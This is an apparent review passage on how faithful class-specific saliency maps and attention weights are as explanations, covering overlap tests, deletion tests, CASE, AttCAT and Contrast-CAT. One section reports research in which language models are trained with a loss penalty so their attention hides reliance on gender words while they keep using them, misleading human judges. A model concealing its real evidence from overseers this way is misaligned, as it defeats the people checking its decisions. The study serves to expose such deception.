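| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
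|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fail (p = 0.87) | pass | fail | fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | pass (p = 0.02) | pass | fail | pass |
| LayerCAM | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Ablation-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Score-CAM | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| CASE | pass | pass | pass | pass |

P-values omitted from the table were below 0.0001 for a pass and 1 for a fail. Grad-CAM did very well against the least likely class but passes on only one network here.

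Failing to reject a null hypothesis does not normally show that it is true. But this test is one-sided, so a p-value of 1 means that the median agreement was very probably above 50 percent. Grad-CAM's p-value of 0.87 on ConvNeXt is inconclusive. Even a clear failure does not mean that the maps were the same, since two maps that share 55 percent of their brightest pixels fail just as two identical maps do. A method with a median of 45 percent passes, although its maps overlap nine times as much as they would by chance.

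Williamson and colleagues call the 50 percent threshold lenient, and nothing in the method requires that value. They also publish histograms of agreement scores, which are more informative than the p-values because they show how far each method's scores are from 50 percent.

Unlike Eriksson and colleagues, Williamson and colleagues did not limit their test to images where the second class was a plausible alternative. If a network gives its first choice a probability of 99.9 percent, its second choice may be nearly arbitrary.

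Score-CAM's pass on ResNet is also hard to reconcile with the paper's sample pictures from the same network, which the caption describes as often "visually identical or absent". A blank map has no meaningful top 5 percent, so its agreement with another map depends on how the software breaks ties.

### Why DenseNet passes

Every method passed on DenseNet. To check that this result didn't depend on a single training run, Williamson and colleagues retrained DenseNet with five random seeds on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and every method passed each time.

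They then counted the active channels, those with an average value above 0.001, in the layer from which they built the maps. In DenseNet's last convolutional layer, fewer than 20 channels were active for most classes, compared with several hundred in the other three networks. They conclude that a method can produce distinct maps when a few selective channels are active, and that having many shared channels blurs the classes together. When they instead used DenseNet's final normalisation layer, one step closer to the output, about 1,050 channels were active, and only CASE and Score-CAM still passed.

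DenseNet-201's last convolutional layer is less sparse than it looks from the counts alone. It has 18 active channels out of 32, about the same proportion as the normalisation layer's 1,050 out of 1,920. The normalisation layer is larger because it also collects the output of earlier layers. The classifier uses all 1,920 channels, so a map built from the last convolutional layer covers less than 2 percent of them. DenseNet's maps may be distinct partly because they leave out most of the channels the classifier uses.

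Rebuffi and colleagues found that Grad-CAM also fails when applied to layers that are too early. Features there carry less information about the class, and Grad-CAM uses the same channel weights at every position. If the channels respond to cats and dogs alike, no weighting of them can separate the two. A method's test result therefore applies only to the layer and network tested.

### How CASE separates the maps

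CASE changes the weights that Grad-CAM gives to the channels. It has four steps:

1. Use a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network mistakes each class for each other class, to find the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target class $u$.
2. Compute the gradient of each of these classes' scores with respect to the feature maps $A$, and average the three gradients into $\bar\gamma$.
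3. Compute the gradient $\gamma_u$ for the target class, and subtract the part of it that points along $\bar\gamma$:

$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\langle \gamma_u, \bar\gamma\rangle}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2 + \epsilon}\,\bar\gamma$$

4. Multiply the feature maps by what is left, and finish the map as Grad-CAM does.

The angle brackets mean that CASE multiplies matching entries of the two gradients and adds the products. The tiny number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

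In the sled dog example, one channel had the values 4 at the muzzle, 1 at the ears and 0 on the snow, and the other had 0, 3 and 0. Suppose the channel weights are 3 and 2 for "husky" and 3 and 1 for "malamute". Grad-CAM gives 12, 9 and 0 for the husky and 12, 6 and 0 for the malamute, so both maps peak at the muzzle. With the malamute as the only contrast class, CASE subtracts 1.1 times (3, 1) from (3, 2). The remaining weights are −0.3 and 0.9, and the husky's map becomes 0, 2.4 and 0. The same calculation for the malamute, where the factor is about 0.85 instead of 1.1, gives about 1.8, 0 and 0. The husky's map now shows only the ears, and the malamute's shows only the muzzle.

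The husky's map is a good answer to "why not a malamute?" because it highlights the ears, the only place where the husky has more evidence. The malamute's map is misleading because it highlights the muzzle, which adds 12 to both classes and so doesn't favour the malamute. The muzzle appears because CASE compares the proportions of the channel weights, and the muzzle channel makes up a larger share of the malamute's weights than of the husky's. If the two sets of weights were exactly proportional, as in the first version of this example, both maps would be blank.

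CASE's perfect record on the overlap test results partly from its design. A network's first and second choices are often classes that it confuses with each other. When they are, CASE removes each one's direction from the other's map before the test compares the two maps. Williamson and colleagues tried 1, 3, 5 and 10 contrast classes and found that the number made little difference.

### Distinct regions and the model's confidence

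To check that the distinct maps were also faithful, Williamson and colleagues removed the brightest pixels for the predicted class and measured how far its probability fell. This is a simple form of the deletion test. An asterisk marks a mean drop that differs significantly from CASE's on the same network:

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.192 | 0.113 | 0.136 | 0.133 |
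| Grad-CAM++ | 0.187 | 0.124 | 0.140 | 0.102* |
| LayerCAM | 0.169* | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.154* |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.170* | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.135 |
| Score-CAM | 0.206 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 0.147* |
| CASE | 0.205 | 0.116 | 0.141 | 0.132 |

CASE beat two methods on ConvNeXt and tied with the rest. On DenseNet and ResNet, no method differed significantly from it. On VGG, it did worse than LayerCAM and Score-CAM. The paper's text also lists Grad-CAM++ among the winners on VGG, but the reported mean for Grad-CAM++ is well below CASE's. The differences are small compared with the variation between images, whose standard deviation is about 0.2 to 0.3 in every cell.

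On VGG, the two tests give nearly opposite results. Only CASE and Grad-CAM++ passed the overlap test, and they had the two smallest drops in confidence, although CASE's was not significantly smaller than Grad-CAM's or Ablation-CAM's. The other networks show no such pattern.

Some of the disagreement between the tests comes from how softmax works. Suppose an ImageNet classifier gives "husky" a score of 10, "malamute" 8 and each of the other 998 classes 0, so the husky's probability is about 85 percent. Suppose also that the muzzle adds 5 to both breeds' scores and the ears add 1 to the husky's alone. Removing the muzzle lowers the husky's probability to about 13 percent, because the other 998 classes then hold most of the probability. Removing the ears lowers it only to about 67 percent. But removing the muzzle leaves the odds between the two breeds at 7.4 to 1 for the husky, while removing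 the ears cuts them to 2.7 to 1. A test that scores maps by the drop in the husky's probability would therefore rank a map of the muzzle above one that correctly shows what separates the breeds.

In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of deletion tests in general. Because these tests follow one class, they cannot show whether a map separates it from a similar one. Their alternative removes between 10 and 90 percent of the pixels, starting with the brightest in the map, and tracks the difference between the two classes' probabilities. But this difference also shrinks when both probabilities fall sharply. In the example, removing the muzzle cuts the husky's lead over the malamute from 73 points to 11, while removing the ears cuts it only to 42, so the muzzle still scores higher on the new measure.

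Eriksson and colleagues avoided this problem by using relative probability, which is one class's probability divided by the sum of the two and so leaves out the other classes. In their bird experiment, the second choice started with a relative probability of 0.288. When they kept only the regions that supported it in an ordinary Grad-CAM map and blurred the rest, the figure rose to 0.461. With the contrastive version of the map it rose to 0.759, overtaking the first choice. When they did the same for the first choice, its relative probability rose from 0.712 to 0.747 with the ordinary map and 0.858 with the contrastive one.

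Contrastive maps had an advantage in this test because their method starts from a probability that already weighs the classes against each other. Still, the result shows that the regions they highlighted mattered to the choice, which low overlap alone cannot show. Williamson and colleagues tracked only the predicted class's probability, so their results don't show whether CASE also finds such regions.

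## Tests of whether attention explanations are faithful

The overlap tests only compare two maps, so they can't show whether either map reflects what the model used. Testing that requires changing something and seeing how the output responds. In 2019 and 2020, several groups working on language models did this with attention weights and disagreed about what the results meant. Most of their experiments used two-class tasks or followed only the predicted class, so we often have to infer from the details what the results imply for class-specific explanations.

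### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace (2019) tested two expectations in *Attention is not Explanation*, using recurrent networks with one attention layer. If attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and a very different set of weights should give a different prediction.

In the first test, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with rankings by the size of each word's gradient and by the change in the prediction when they deleted the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which ranges from −1 to 1, like Spearman's rank correlation. The average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 on IMDB, a set of film reviews. On newsgroup posts it was 0.08 for baseball and 0.13 for hockey. When they replaced the recurrent layer with one that processes each word separately,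 the average rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the two-class tasks.

For the second, they shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and left the rest of the network unchanged. The median change in the output was often tiny, even when one word had held most of the weight. They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but change the prediction by at most 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial weights highlighted "was". The model's output was 0.01 in both cases, so the adversarial weights account for either class, "positive" or "negative", as well as the originals do.

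The main exception was the positive class in a task that predicted diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. When the network predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction a lot, and very different adversarial weights were hard to find. When it predicted no diabetes, they were easy to find. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few telltale words identify the positive class. A summary rarely contains an equally clear sign that a patient does not have diabetes, so the average vector is probably much the same wherever the weights fall. One model's heatmaps can therefore be informative for one class and nearly arbitrary for the other. The rank correlations do not show this difference, since τ with the gradients was lower for diabetes (0.38) than for no diabetes (0.47).

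### Removing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used tasks with five or ten classes: star ratings for reviews, and topics for questions on Yahoo Answers. They tested only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, whatever those vectors contain. To remove a vector, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to one, and reran the final layer. Without the rescaling, the average vector would shrink toward zero in a way that never occurred in training.

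Removing the vector with the largest attention weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one, but it seldom changed the predicted class. In networks that average words into sentences and then sentences into a document, the predicted class stayed the same after either removal in 84 to 90 percent of texts.

They then removed vectors one after another, from the top of a ranking down, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared the order given by attention weights with a random order, with the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each weight, and with the product of gradient and weight. In the simple classifier, where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$, this gradient is

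$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial \alpha_i} = p_c\Big(w_c^\top h_i - \sum_k p_k\, w_k^\top h_i\Big)$$

The bracket compares the position's evidence for the winning class with its average evidence for all classes, so the gradient ranking already contrasts the classes.

The classifier labelled the headline "minister praises striker" as sport with a probability of 60 percent. The gradients are about −1.0 for "minister", 0 for "praises" and 1.2 for "striker". If words are removed in order of their gradient ranking, "striker" goes first, and the probability of sport drops to about 6 percent. "Minister" and "striker" have the same attention weight, so if words are removed in order of attention, "minister" may go first, which raises the probability to about 97 percent.

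The trained networks behaved similarly. In every model whose vectors contained information from neighbouring words, the gradient ranking beat the attention ranking on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it lost on. In 10 of those 16 models, the gradient ranking found a smaller set for more than half of the texts. In models that processed each word separately, attention did about as well as gradients or better, though the product of the two often did better than either.

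Serrano and Smith concede that some of the gradient's lead must come from its access to the predicted class, because the test measures only whether the model's top prediction changes. Under a looser definition of importance, a large weight should mark whatever pushes hardest toward any class, but they had no good way to measure that. A class-agnostic ranking might do better on such a test.

### What the reply rescued

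Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no model had produced Jain and Wallace's adversarial attention weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for weights separately for each text and let each weight vary freely, whereas a trained network computes all its attention weights with one set of parameters. A model for a two-class task outputs a single number, and the average film review in the data has 179 words, so the search unsurprisingly found other weights that gave the same result.

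"Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) proposes four tests and runs them on two-class tasks. In the first, Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the learned attention weights with equal weights on every word and trained the networks again. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on business versus world news. They dropped the two news datasets from the later tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

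In the second test, they trained the network eight times from different random starting points. The attention weights stayed fairly stable on short film reviews but already varied a lot between runs for patients without diabetes, which makes the adversarial weights for that class less surprising.

The third test took the weights from a trained recurrent network and froze them into a simpler network that looks at each word separately. If the weights mark words that matter, the simpler network should do better with them than without. The fourth trained an adversary, a complete network whose loss rewards it for matching the original's predictions while moving its attention weights away from the original's:

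$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

TVD measures the distance between the two networks' predictions, KL measures how far the adversary's weights $\alpha_a$ are from the original weights $\alpha_b$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. They then gave the adversary's weights to the simpler network as well. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | IMDB |
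|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent network's weights were better than those the simpler network learned itself. The adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the exception, anemia, to that dataset's skew toward positive cases, which are hard to classify without a few telltale words.

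The reply therefore supported the claim that trained attention weights are more than arbitrary numbers, since a different network can use them. It did not establish that there is one true explanation, because adversaries with weights already far from the originals matched the original F1 on all four tasks, scoring 0.775 on diabetes and 0.906 on IMDB. The adversaries in the table used a stronger setting. On diabetes, that adversary's own F1 dropped to 0.690, so its poor result there may come partly from a worse model.

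These tests also do not support a class-specific interpretation of the weights, because the simpler network uses the same weights for both classes. Wiegreffe and Pinter did split the adversary results by class, and the weights for patients with diabetes were again the hardest to change.

### Where the weights matter more

The debate had mostly been about classifying a single text. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) shuffled the attention weights of trained models on a wider range of tasks. Accuracy fell by 4.2 points on average on the single-text datasets. On SNLI, where the model judges how one sentence relates to another, it fell by 41 points from 75.7. A translation model lost nearly all of its score. They argue that attention over a single text acts as a gate, scaling each word's vector, and that such weights therefore cannot reflect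 the model's reasoning. That conclusion seems too strong, since the gate could still give the largest weights to the words that matter.

The success of trained adversaries also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied them to question answering and inference, where they failed to produce different weights. In those tasks, the query comes from the second text, so the heatmap changes with the question, but all candidate answers to one question still share the same heatmap.

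*How (Un)Faithful is Attention?* (Amini and Kosseim, 2022) uses the trained adversary to compute a single score. The score is the change in predictions divided by the change in attention weights, with both changes scaled to run from 0 to 1. A score near 0 means that the weights could change a lot without affecting the output. On IMDB, a recurrent network scored 0.08 and a network that processes words separately scored 0.38.

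They also built artificial reviews of 50 to 100 words and controlled how many of the words carried sentiment. The network without a recurrent layer scored 0.82 when one word carried sentiment and almost 0 when every word did, because attention could then move from one useful word to another. All the sentiment words in a review agreed with its label, so no review contained evidence for competing classes.

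### Models trained to hide their evidence

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, asked whether a dishonest developer could exploit this freedom. They chose a set of forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the training loss:

$$-\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in \text{forbidden}} \alpha_i\Big)$$

The penalty grows as the forbidden words receive more of the attention. In one task, the model reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a surgeon or another kind of physician. The researchers removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so that words like "Ms." became useful evidence, and then forbade those words.

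An ordinary recurrent network put 50.3 percent of its attention on the gender words and was 96.4 percent accurate. With the penalty, it put 0.08 percent on them and was just as accurate. A network without access to the gender words reached only 93.3 percent, so the penalised network must still have been using them. BERT gave similar results. The method failed only on film reviews padded with an irrelevant sentence, where the two smaller networks lost much of their accuracy.

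The networks differed in how they used words that received little attention. On a task where pronouns alone determined the label, Pruthi and colleagues set the pronouns' attention weights to zero after training. The recurrent network still classified over 99 percent of texts correctly because it had already copied the information into the vectors of neighbouring words. Accuracy fell to about 50 percent for a network without a recurrent layer, which had compensated for the small weights by making the pronouns' vectors larger.

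The products $\alpha_i(w_c^\top h_i)$ would expose the second trick but not the first. If a word's weight falls from 0.4 to 0.004 and its vector grows a hundredfold, the word nearly vanishes from the attention heatmap, but its contribution to each class score stays the same. If the word's information has moved to a neighbouring word, its contribution appears in the neighbour's product instead.

For each kind of attention, three graduate students looked at 50 predictions with highlighted words and judged whether gender had influenced them. They thought it had influenced 66 percent of the predictions shown with ordinary attention and none of those shown with the manipulated weights. They also rated how well the highlighted words captured the model's reasons, and the ordinary weights scored 3.00 out of 4 and the manipulated ones 2.67. The weights from Wiegreffe and Pinter's kind of adversary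 scored only 1.00, probably because they usually concentrated on one uninformative word. Three judges is a very small sample, but they agreed almost perfectly.

### Does the largest weight push the right way?

The tests so far ask how much a word matters. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, ask whether it counts for or against the predicted class. Their test takes the position $i^*$ whose explanation score $s_i$ is largest in absolute value, removes it, and measures the change in the probability of the predicted class $\hat c$:

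$$\Delta C = p_{\hat c}(x) - p_{\hat c}(x \setminus i^*)$$

The explanation violates faithfulness if $s_{i^*}$ and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. Suppose an attention heatmap for the headline breaks the tie in favour of "minister". The weight is positive, but removing the word raises the probability of sport, so the explanation violates faithfulness.

The researchers ran the test on nine datasets with 2 to 3,130 classes. The table gives the average percentage of violations for some of the methods. The first column covers simpler networks with attention, mostly recurrent or convolutional.

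| Explanation | Simpler attention networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5 | 46.8 |
| Raw attention | 30.9 | 45.4 |
| Attention rollout | – | 43.4 |
| Input × gradient | 12.1 | 50.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5 | 41.9 |
| Attention × gradient | 6.9 | 28.7 |
| Attention × gradient, all layers | – | 21.2 |

In transformers, raw attention was hardly better than random scores at this task. Multiplying it by the gradient of the class score helped greatly, but more than a fifth of the best method's top positions still affected the prediction in the wrong direction. Violations were also more common in the simpler networks when they had more layers.

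Attention weights can't be negative, so they don't show whether a word supports or opposes a class. Testing them for direction is still reasonable, because people who present them as the reason for a prediction usually mean that the highlighted parts support it. The lack of direction is also a problem when the same heatmap is used to explain different classes. In a two-class model the probabilities sum to one, so removing a word that lowers one probability raises the other. If heatmaps violate the test on 31 percent of texts for the predicted class, the same heatmaps read as support for the other class violate it on about 69 percent, ignoring cases where the probabilities don't change. Liu and colleagues tested only the predicted class.

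They credit much of the improvement to the gradient's sign, but their own breakdown suggests that its size matters at least as much. On VQA 2.0, a set of questions about images, raw attention violated the test in 40 percent of cases and attention times gradient in 6 percent. Keeping only the gradient's sign gave 27 percent, and keeping only its absolute value gave 25 percent. On news topics, the sign alone gave 18 percent and the absolute value alone gave 7 percent. The absolute value can only change which position ranks highest, so raw attention often seems to rank the wrong position first.

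The test checks only the top-ranked position in each input, and Liu and colleagues note that lower-ranked positions often had the right sign even when the top one didn't. That may be why four common faithfulness scores, which are computed by removing many positions at once, barely differed between explanations that failed the test and those that passed.

### Deletion and insertion on breast scans

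A deletion test removes positions in order of claimed importance and tracks the probability of one class. If the order is faithful, the probability falls quickly and the area under its curve is small. An insertion test starts from an empty input and restores positions in the same order, so a faithful order gives a large area.

In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) ran removal tests of this kind on BERT classifiers for film reviews and news topics. Scores built from raw attention did notably worse than scores that combined attention with class gradients. The best method that used attention and gradients did about as well as SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution by masking many combinations of words.

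However, they removed words in order of absolute score and measured how far the class's probability fell. If a method correctly gave "minister" a large negative score for sport, this test would remove the word early and give the method a lower score, because removing it raises the probability of sport.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, separated the effect of using the class from the rest of each method. Their model is a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They compared seven kinds of map on 116 test scans, removing 5 percent of the patches at a time. Two of the seven, last-layer attention and attention rollout, are class-agnostic. For the five that use class gradients, they also made a class-agnostic version by averaging the maps for the three classes. These are the deletion scores, where lower is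 better:

| Map | For one class | Averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| GMAR | 0.445 | 0.444 |

Last-layer attention scored 0.407, attention rollout 0.413 and a random order 0.512. Gradient attention rollout, which multiplies each layer's attention by class gradients before combining the layers, clearly outperformed plain attention when the researchers computed it for one class. The averaged version did not outperform plain attention, though it still beat the random order. Insertion scores followed the same pattern, with 0.621 for the class-specific version, 0.537 for the averaged one and 0.562 for last-layer attention.

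The headline example shows why averaging does this. The products for "minister" are 1.2 for politics and −0.4 for sport, and those for "striker" are −0.4 and 1.6. Averaging their absolute values gives 0.8 and 1.0, which is close to the tie in the attention weights. A deletion test for politics would then remove "striker" first, and the probability of politics would rise. In the scans, a patch that looks like a tumour probably counts for "malignant" and against "no lesion", but an averaged map marks it as important for both.

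Poolpol and colleagues conclude that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from information about the class, which these methods are meant to add, rather than from how they build the map. The size of the effect is less certain because the averaged versions also replaced positive gradients with absolute ones, and so lost the sign as well as the class. Losing the sign may be why Grad-CAM fell so far, since it sums many channels whose positive and negative weights normally offset one another.

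Class gradients did not guarantee an advantage either. Grad-SAM, HiResCAM and GMAR did no better than last-layer attention even when computed for one class, and averaging barely changed them. Their maps may have been class-specific without being class-discriminative, but the study did not measure overlap. The study also tested only one model, which had an accuracy of 0.57. The researchers argue that a map should reflect what a model does whether or not the model is good.

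### Unnatural inputs

To delete a patch, a tester has to put something in its place, and Poolpol and colleagues tried four ways. They painted patches black or white with values far outside the range of the scans, filled them with the darkest value in the same image, or blocked them inside the transformer so that no other patch could attend to them. The deletion scores for the class-specific maps changed with the method:

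| Map | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout ranked first with black patches, Grad-CAM ranked first with white patches or the darkest value, and the two tied under attention masking. These differences are well within the margins of error, but the gap between the best map and the random order changed more. With black patches, the best map beat the random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. The model was never trained on patches that dark, and its confidence probably dropped sharply wherever they appeared, so the choice of patches made little difference.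 With attention masking, the best maps beat the random order by 0.176.

The researchers prefer attention masking because it removes a patch from the calculation without changing the others. This is probably the best of the four options, but a scan with most of its patches missing is still unlike anything in ordinary training. The study reports two scores for GMAR under attention masking, 0.412 and 0.445, so GMAR's rank is unclear.

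The same difficulty affects the tests on text. Liu and colleagues averaged their results over three kinds of removal: deleting the word, setting its attention weights to zero and replacing it with a mask symbol. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one kind of removal, but it can hide disagreement between them. Serrano and Smith set weights to zero in the last attention layer, which keeps the input natural but does not remove information about the word that the network has already copied into neighbouring vectors.

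### Predicted class or true class

A deletion test also has to track the probability of one class, either the one the model predicts or the correct one. These differ whenever the model is wrong, which for the breast MRI model, with an accuracy of 0.57, is about 50 of the 116 scans. Poolpol and colleagues say this choice can affect results but do not compare the two options.

Suppose the classifier labels the headline sport, but the correct label is politics. A faithful map for sport ranks "striker" first. Removing that word lowers the probability of sport from 60 to 6 percent and raises the probability of politics from 40 to 94 percent. The map gets a very good deletion score if the tester measures the probability of the predicted class, and a very poor one if the tester measures the probability of the true class.

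With a class-specific method, the tester should compute the map for the class whose probability the test follows. A developer who wants to know why the model chose the wrong class needs one map for that class and one for the correct class, each scored on its own class. An attention heatmap cannot be matched to a class in this way, so its score on a misclassified input depends on which class the tester follows.

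## Computing a separate map for each class from a trained model

Unlike an attention weight, the gradient of a class score is always specific to one class, so several research groups have combined the two. Their methods leave the trained model unchanged, and most need only one extra backward pass for each class a user asks about.

### Attention times the class gradient

In the simple classifier, the gradient of a class score with respect to an attention weight is

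$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial \alpha_i} = w_c^\top h_i$$

The product of attention and gradient at position $i$ is therefore exactly what that position adds to the class score. Many methods then set the negative products to zero. For "minister praises striker", this leaves only "minister" for the politics class and only "striker" for the sport class.

A transformer has a table of attention weights for every head in every layer, with one row for each position. Let $A^{(l,m)}$ be the table for head $m$ of layer $l$. The method multiplies each entry by the gradient of the class score, keeps the positive results and averages over the $M$ heads:

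$$\bar A^{(l)}_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^{(l,m)}} \odot A^{(l,m)}\right)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entrywise multiplication. To combine the layers, the method starts with $R$ as the identity matrix, so that each position consists only of itself, and updates it from the first layer to the last with $R \leftarrow R + \bar A^{(l)}_c R$. The [CLS] row of the final $R$ is the map for class $c$.

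This is a simplified version of the method in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, by Chefer, Gur and Wolf. The original uses a relevance score where the successor uses the attention weight:

1. Give the score of class $c$ a relevance of 1 and every other class score a relevance of 0.
2. Pass the relevance back through the network. Each layer divides an output's relevance among its inputs in proportion to how much each contributed, counting only positive contributions.
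3. Rescale the shares wherever the network combines two computed quantities, for example in a skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output.
4. Multiply the relevance that reaches each attention table by the gradient, then remove negative values, average the heads and combine the layers as above.

Without the third step, the relevance values can become very large. For example, if a skip connection adds 1,000 and −999 to get 1, splitting a relevance of 1 proportionally gives the two branches 1,000 and −999. These still sum to 1, but the next layer's shares are then computed from very large values. Rescaling gives each branch about 0.5 instead.

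Chefer and colleagues masked the pixels of ImageNet photographs from most to least relevant and measured the area under the network's accuracy curve, where lower is better. Their method scored 17.0, attention rollout 20.1, last-layer attention 24.0 and a version of Grad-CAM 34.1. Replacing the gradient with the attention weights raised their score only to 18.2, so most of the advantage did not come from the gradient. This test is a weak measure of class separation, because most ImageNet photographs show one main object. Their evidence for class separation is a set of example photographs of two animals, such as an elephant and a zebra. Their method produced different maps for the two animals, while every other method except Grad-CAM produced similar maps for both.

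*There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) multiplies attention by the gradient, then combines the layers separately for each head instead of merging the heads first. In each head's result, it sets values far above the average to one and the rest to zero, then adds up the heads. On photographs of Mexican buildings, the class-specific version had a deletion score of 0.282 (lower is better), against 0.323 for the version without gradients and 0.345 for attention rollout. It also matched where people looked slightly better, with a correlation of 0.489, against 0.450 and 0.410. The viewers were identifying each building's style, so their gaze shows where people look for evidence in general and can't show whether a map suits one style better than another.

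Their formula doesn't remove negative values before it multiplies the layers, so two negative entries in successive layers can multiply into a positive one. Evidence against a class may then count as evidence for it.

### AttCAT

Qiang, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *AttCAT*, argue that attention weights ignore the size of the vectors they average and everything that flows through the skip connections. Their method brings in the vectors themselves. If $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for word $i$ after layer $l$, and $\alpha_i^{(l,m)}$ is the word's attention weight in head $m$ of that layer, the word's score for class $c$ is

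$$s_{i,c} = \sum_l \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \alpha_i^{(l,m)} \left( h_i^{(l)} \cdot \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_i^{(l)}} \right)$$

The part in brackets estimates how much the vector contributes to the class score, as in Grad-CAM but without averaging over positions. AttCAT keeps negative scores. For the sentence "i do not like this movie", which BERT classifies as negative, "not" scored 0.72 and "like" scored −0.37.

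In the same example, the last layer contributes 0.00 for every word. Qiang and colleagues attribute the fading scores in deep layers to vectors that grow more alike. The last layer's zeros have a simpler cause. The classifier reads only the [CLS] vector, so the final vector of any other word has no effect on the classifier's score, and its gradient is exactly zero.

Deleting words in order of score lowered the predicted class's probability on IMDB by an average of 0.528 for AttCAT, 0.421 for Chefer and colleagues' method and 0.298 for raw attention. AttCAT also produced the largest fall on four of the five other datasets. The exception was duplicate-question detection, where the fall was 0.139 for AttCAT and 0.145 for Chefer and colleagues' method.

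To check that the maps changed with the class, Qiang and colleagues ranked the word positions by score for each class and computed Kendall's τ between the rankings. On short film reviews, the average τ was 0.018 for AttCAT, 0.336 for Chefer and colleagues' method, and 0.955 for an older method that stops passing relevance back at the last attention layer.

As they define it, this measure is hard to interpret because it compares the lists of positions rather than the words' ranks. Suppose two rankings of a 100-word text are identical except that one word moves from first place to last. The usual τ between the rankings is 0.96. But every other entry in the list has moved up one place, so τ between the lists is typically near 0. Completely reversing a ranking also gives about 0 on average. A value near 1 shows that a method ignores the class, but a value near 0 can occur even when two maps are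 almost the same.

### Subtracting the vectors of another text

AttCAT can give a high score to a word whose vector mostly holds features that have nothing to do with the class. For the review "It is very slow", which BERT classifies as negative, it failed to pick out "slow". Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, remove such features by subtracting the vectors of a reference text:

$$s_{i,c} = \sum_l \hat\alpha_i^{(l)} \left( \big(h_i^{(l)} - r_i^{(l)}\big) \cdot \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_i^{(l)}} \right)$$

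Here $\hat\alpha_i^{(l)}$ is the word's average attention weight in layer $l$, and $r_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at the same position in the reference text. The reference is a training text that the model scores below 0.001 for class $c$. The method stores 30 references per class and makes a map with each. It then tests every map by deleting its highest-scoring words, and averages only the maps whose deletions lower the class's probability much more than usual.

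The researchers also tried references chosen at random and references from the same class as the input. AttCAT uses no reference. The table gives the average fall in the predicted class's probability as they removed more of the top words, so higher is better.

| Reference texts | Amazon | Yelp | Short film reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low score for the class | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.654 | 0.738 |
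| Random | 0.513 | 0.496 | 0.433 | 0.634 |
| Same class | 0.144 | 0.159 | 0.089 | 0.124 |
| None (AttCAT) | 0.527 | 0.470 | 0.461 | 0.644 |

Same-class references did far worse than raw attention, which scored between 0.335 and 0.424. We would expect this if the subtraction works as intended, because two negative reviews share the features that make them negative, and subtracting one from the other removes that evidence. Random references did about as well as no reference. The choice of reference therefore matters much more than the subtraction itself.

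The comparison with AttCAT is less convincing. Contrast-CAT uses a deletion test to choose its maps, and Han and colleagues then score the result with a very similar test. AttCAT produces only one map, so it can't select, and some of the gap between the two methods probably comes from this difference. The description of the ablation doesn't make clear whether the random and same-class versions also used selection.

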